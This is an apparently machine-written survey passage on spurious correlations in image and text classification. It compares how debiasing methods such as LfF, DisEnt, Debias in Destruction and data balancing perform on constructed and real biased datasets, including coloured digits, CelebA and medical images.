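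An example shows why a rare cue leads to low prevalence. Suppose 10% of photographs contain a certain object, and 95% of those are labeled positive. If half of all labels are positive, 45% of the other photographs must be positive, because 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.5. The magnitude is 0.83 for the object's presence but only 0.005 for its absence. Both values of a two-valued cue can be strongly biased only if each is about as common as the class it goes with. Builders of benchmarks often arrange this, but many objects in ordinary photographs are rare.

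The evidence that real bias is usually weak and rare comes from only a few datasets, and Kuang and colleagues show an exception in CelebA, where heavy makeup and gender form the same pattern as in the constructed benchmarks. They also measure one attribute at a time, so they can miss several weak cues that together predict the label well.

### What happened under weaker bias

Kuang and colleagues built new versions of the ten-colour digits to test whether existing methods cope with weaker bias. In the standard version, 98% of the images in each colour show the digit paired with that colour. In another, only one colour is paired with a digit. In the weak version, 50% of the images in each colour show the paired digit, compared with 10% by chance. The table shows an MLP's accuracy on balanced test images.

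| Training | Strong bias, all colours | Strong bias, one colour | Weak bias, all colours | No bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 53.4% | 89.8% | 91.7% | 94.1% |
| LfF | 64.6% | 63.3% | 69.7% | 70.2% |
| DisEnt | 67.4% | 72.2% | 74.9% | 75.2% |
| LfF with the fix | 68.0% | 89.1% | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| DisEnt with the fix | 70.5% | 89.0% | 91.4% | 92.2% |

LfF gains 11 points under the standard strong bias and loses 22 to 27 points in the other three columns. DisEnt, which also trains a biased helper network and then swaps features between images to create unusual combinations, shows the same pattern.

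The failure comes from the helper. If most images have no useful shortcut, the helper learns the real task from them and soon classifies them well. The main network learns mostly from the helper's mistakes, so it gives little weight to the images without a useful shortcut, although they are the best examples it has.

Kuang and colleagues' fix, Debias in Destruction (DiD), prevents the helper from learning the real task. It cuts each of the helper's training images into patches and shuffles them, which destroys the digit's shape but leaves its colour. For text, it shuffles the words. The main network still trains on intact examples. The user must know which feature matters for the task and be able to destroy it without destroying the shortcut. For hair colour in CelebA, Kuang and colleagues removed the colour from the photographs instead of shuffling patches.

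The fix removes most of the harm, but both methods still score slightly below plain training when the bias is weak or absent. In the one-colour version, they do better than plain training on the rare images that matter most, where that colour appears with the wrong digit. LfF with the fix scored 90.5% on these images, compared with 85.2% for plain training.

These experiments cover only methods that work without group labels, so they don't show that resampling or GroupDRO would fail in the same way. Kuang and colleagues also kept the default settings from the original papers. Tuning how strongly LfF's helper favours easy examples might avoid some of the 24-point loss on unbiased digits.

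The new datasets are also less like real data than their names suggest. Each colour in the weak version has a magnitude of 0.37 nats, which is above the threshold of 0.1, so the prevalence is 1, although Kuang and colleagues describe it as low. In the one-colour version, the other nine colours almost never appear with the paired digit. If all ten colours are equally common, that alone gives each of the nine a magnitude of 0.29, which is also above the threshold. Both versions are therefore more biased than COCO by Kuang and colleagues' measure.

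*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found a similar dependence on bias strength in medical data with a different family of methods, those designed to work across hospitals. These methods significantly outperformed plain training only when the injected correlation was so extreme that plain training did worse than chance on test data with the correlation reversed. Even then, they performed far worse than a network trained without the added correlation.

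### The same correlation can need a different treatment

Two datasets can have equally strong correlations for different reasons. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, showed that the reason determines whether balancing the data works. Their version of balancing gives each example with label $y$ and attribute $z$ the weight

$$\frac{P(y)\,P(z)}{P(y,z)}$$

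which makes label and attribute independent. They then tried it on tasks where they had controlled how the correlation arose. The table gives results on test data without the correlation.

| Task | Training data | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with red or blue noise | Correlated | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Digits with red or blue noise | Balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| The same, plus a green cross that also correlates with the label | Balanced for the noise only | 64.7% | 55.5% |
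| Digits whose noise colour depends on the label and the attribute | Balanced | 67.2% | 0.0% |
| Product reviews with artificial word endings | Equal classes, but correlated | 55.8% | 9.2% |
| Product reviews with artificial word endings | Balanced | 58.3% | 39.9% |

Balancing works very well in the first task. In the second, the network can still use the green cross. In the third, the noise colour contains information about the label that balancing label against attribute doesn't remove.

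In the review task, the text influences the label, which is whether readers rate the review as helpful, whereas in the digit task the label determines what the image looks like. A hidden factor also links the helpfulness rating to the artificial word endings. Among reviews rated helpful, those that the hidden factor did not boost tend to have better text. Balancing by rating and ending therefore creates a new link between text quality and the ending.

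This matters when a user combines two methods. Schrouff and colleagues added a penalty that makes the network's scores independent of the word endings. On the original reviews, the penalty made accuracy stable across different strengths of correlation. On the balanced reviews, a moderate penalty made accuracy less stable, because hiding the endings there also hid part of what made a review helpful. A related penalty markedly improved accuracy on the worst group in the task with the mixed noise colour, but reduced it to chance in the task with the green cross.

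On real photographs, it is harder to establish why mitigation falls short. Schrouff and colleagues trained a CNN to recognize blond hair in CelebA. Balancing hair colour against gender raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, still far below the average accuracy of 83.9%. A penalty on the original data almost eliminated the equalized odds gap, but worst-group accuracy fell to 14.6%. The researchers suspect that another factor, not annotated in the data, influences the label, because the green cross had produced a similar pattern. This diagnosis is plausible but not firm, since the test set had only 400 images.

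*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) illustrates at least three ways medical images can acquire a bias. Clinics in one region may refer patients for ultrasound later, so the same disease looks more advanced there. Unequal access to healthcare may make a disease more common in one group. A language model that extracts diagnoses from written reports may make more mistakes in some languages. In the last case, reweighting would give the wrong diagnoses more influence, and the obvious remedy is to correct them.

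Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, proved a limit on methods such as LAFTR that remove information about the attribute from the features. Suppose an ideal classifier, trained on unlimited data, uses only information that helps predict the label. If it uses the attribute, the attribute will help equally in test data from the same distribution, so removing it can only lower accuracy. If it doesn't, there is nothing to remove. Such a method can therefore improve accuracy only if the link between attribute and label weakens or disappears when the classifier is used.

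Real networks train on limited data, so the proof does not exclude a gain in practice. But Jones and colleagues found no gain when training and test data matched, in 660 training runs on medical images covering 11 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. This helps explain why adversarial methods rarely beat plain training in benchmarks that split one dataset at random.

They then injected each of the three biases into one group and tested on clean data. Hiding the attribute helped the disadvantaged group only when the bias had changed how the disease looked and a network could easily recognize the group from the image. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1, networks scored 0.64 for recognizing sex in photographs of the retina and 0.99 in chest X-rays. For the two medical tasks in NH-Fair, the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, the scores are 0.80 for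 age and 0.89 for skin type. Hiding the attribute usually did harm in this range.

The same property determines whether a bias does damage. Jones and Glocker describe an experiment that relabelled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy. Accuracy fell significantly only where networks could recognize the group with a score above 0.9. At lower scores, the network had to treat both groups alike, so the correct labels in the other group largely compensated for the wrong ones.

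The cause of a bias also affects how to measure it. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness when accurate data reflect real disparities. They recommend stating the causal assumptions behind a comparison of groups.

### The case for constructed bias

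Jones et al. doubt that injected bias captures the complexity of real bias, but they used it because a proper test on real bias is rarely possible. Such a test would need biased training data and unbiased test data for the same task. Researchers seldom know all the biases in a real dataset, and anyone who had the unbiased data could train on them. Kuang et al. and Schrouff et al. also relied on altered digits for much of their evidence against existing methods.

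Constructed datasets let researchers separate causes that occur together. *Mind the Tail* (2026) presents a method that selects a small training set with a wide range of visual concepts. On Waterbirds, 18.8% of the images it chose had the unusual background, compared with less than 10% for other selection methods. To test whether this difference alone explained the method's good worst-group accuracy, the researchers drew random sets with the same number of images from each group. Worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with these sets, up from 52.3% with ordinary random selection but still below their method. The mix of groups therefore accounts for 11 points of the improvement but not all of it. Reaching this conclusion requires a background label for every image.

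Some critics of the existing datasets still favour constructed bias. *Spawrious* (2023) calls coloured digits over-simplistic because real correlations involve complex backgrounds, and it introduces another benchmark in which the experimenter controls the correlation. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) raises an objection that finer control does not answer: the usual benchmarks contain few correlations, in narrow tasks where the researchers know the groups beforehand. A user who hasn't yet discovered the bias in their data doesn't know the groups.

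Datasets with constructed bias are better at exposing failures than at predicting gains. LfF's large loss on unbiased digits is a good reason for caution, since users often can't rule out that their own data have little bias. Its gain under strong bias is much less informative. In NH-Fair, there were large gains on Waterbirds, but similar gains were hard to find on photographs of people.

As with HEX, however, failure at one correlation strength does not prove that a method is useless. LfF's accuracy first rose and then fell as Kuang and colleagues gradually strengthened the correlation in the coloured digits.
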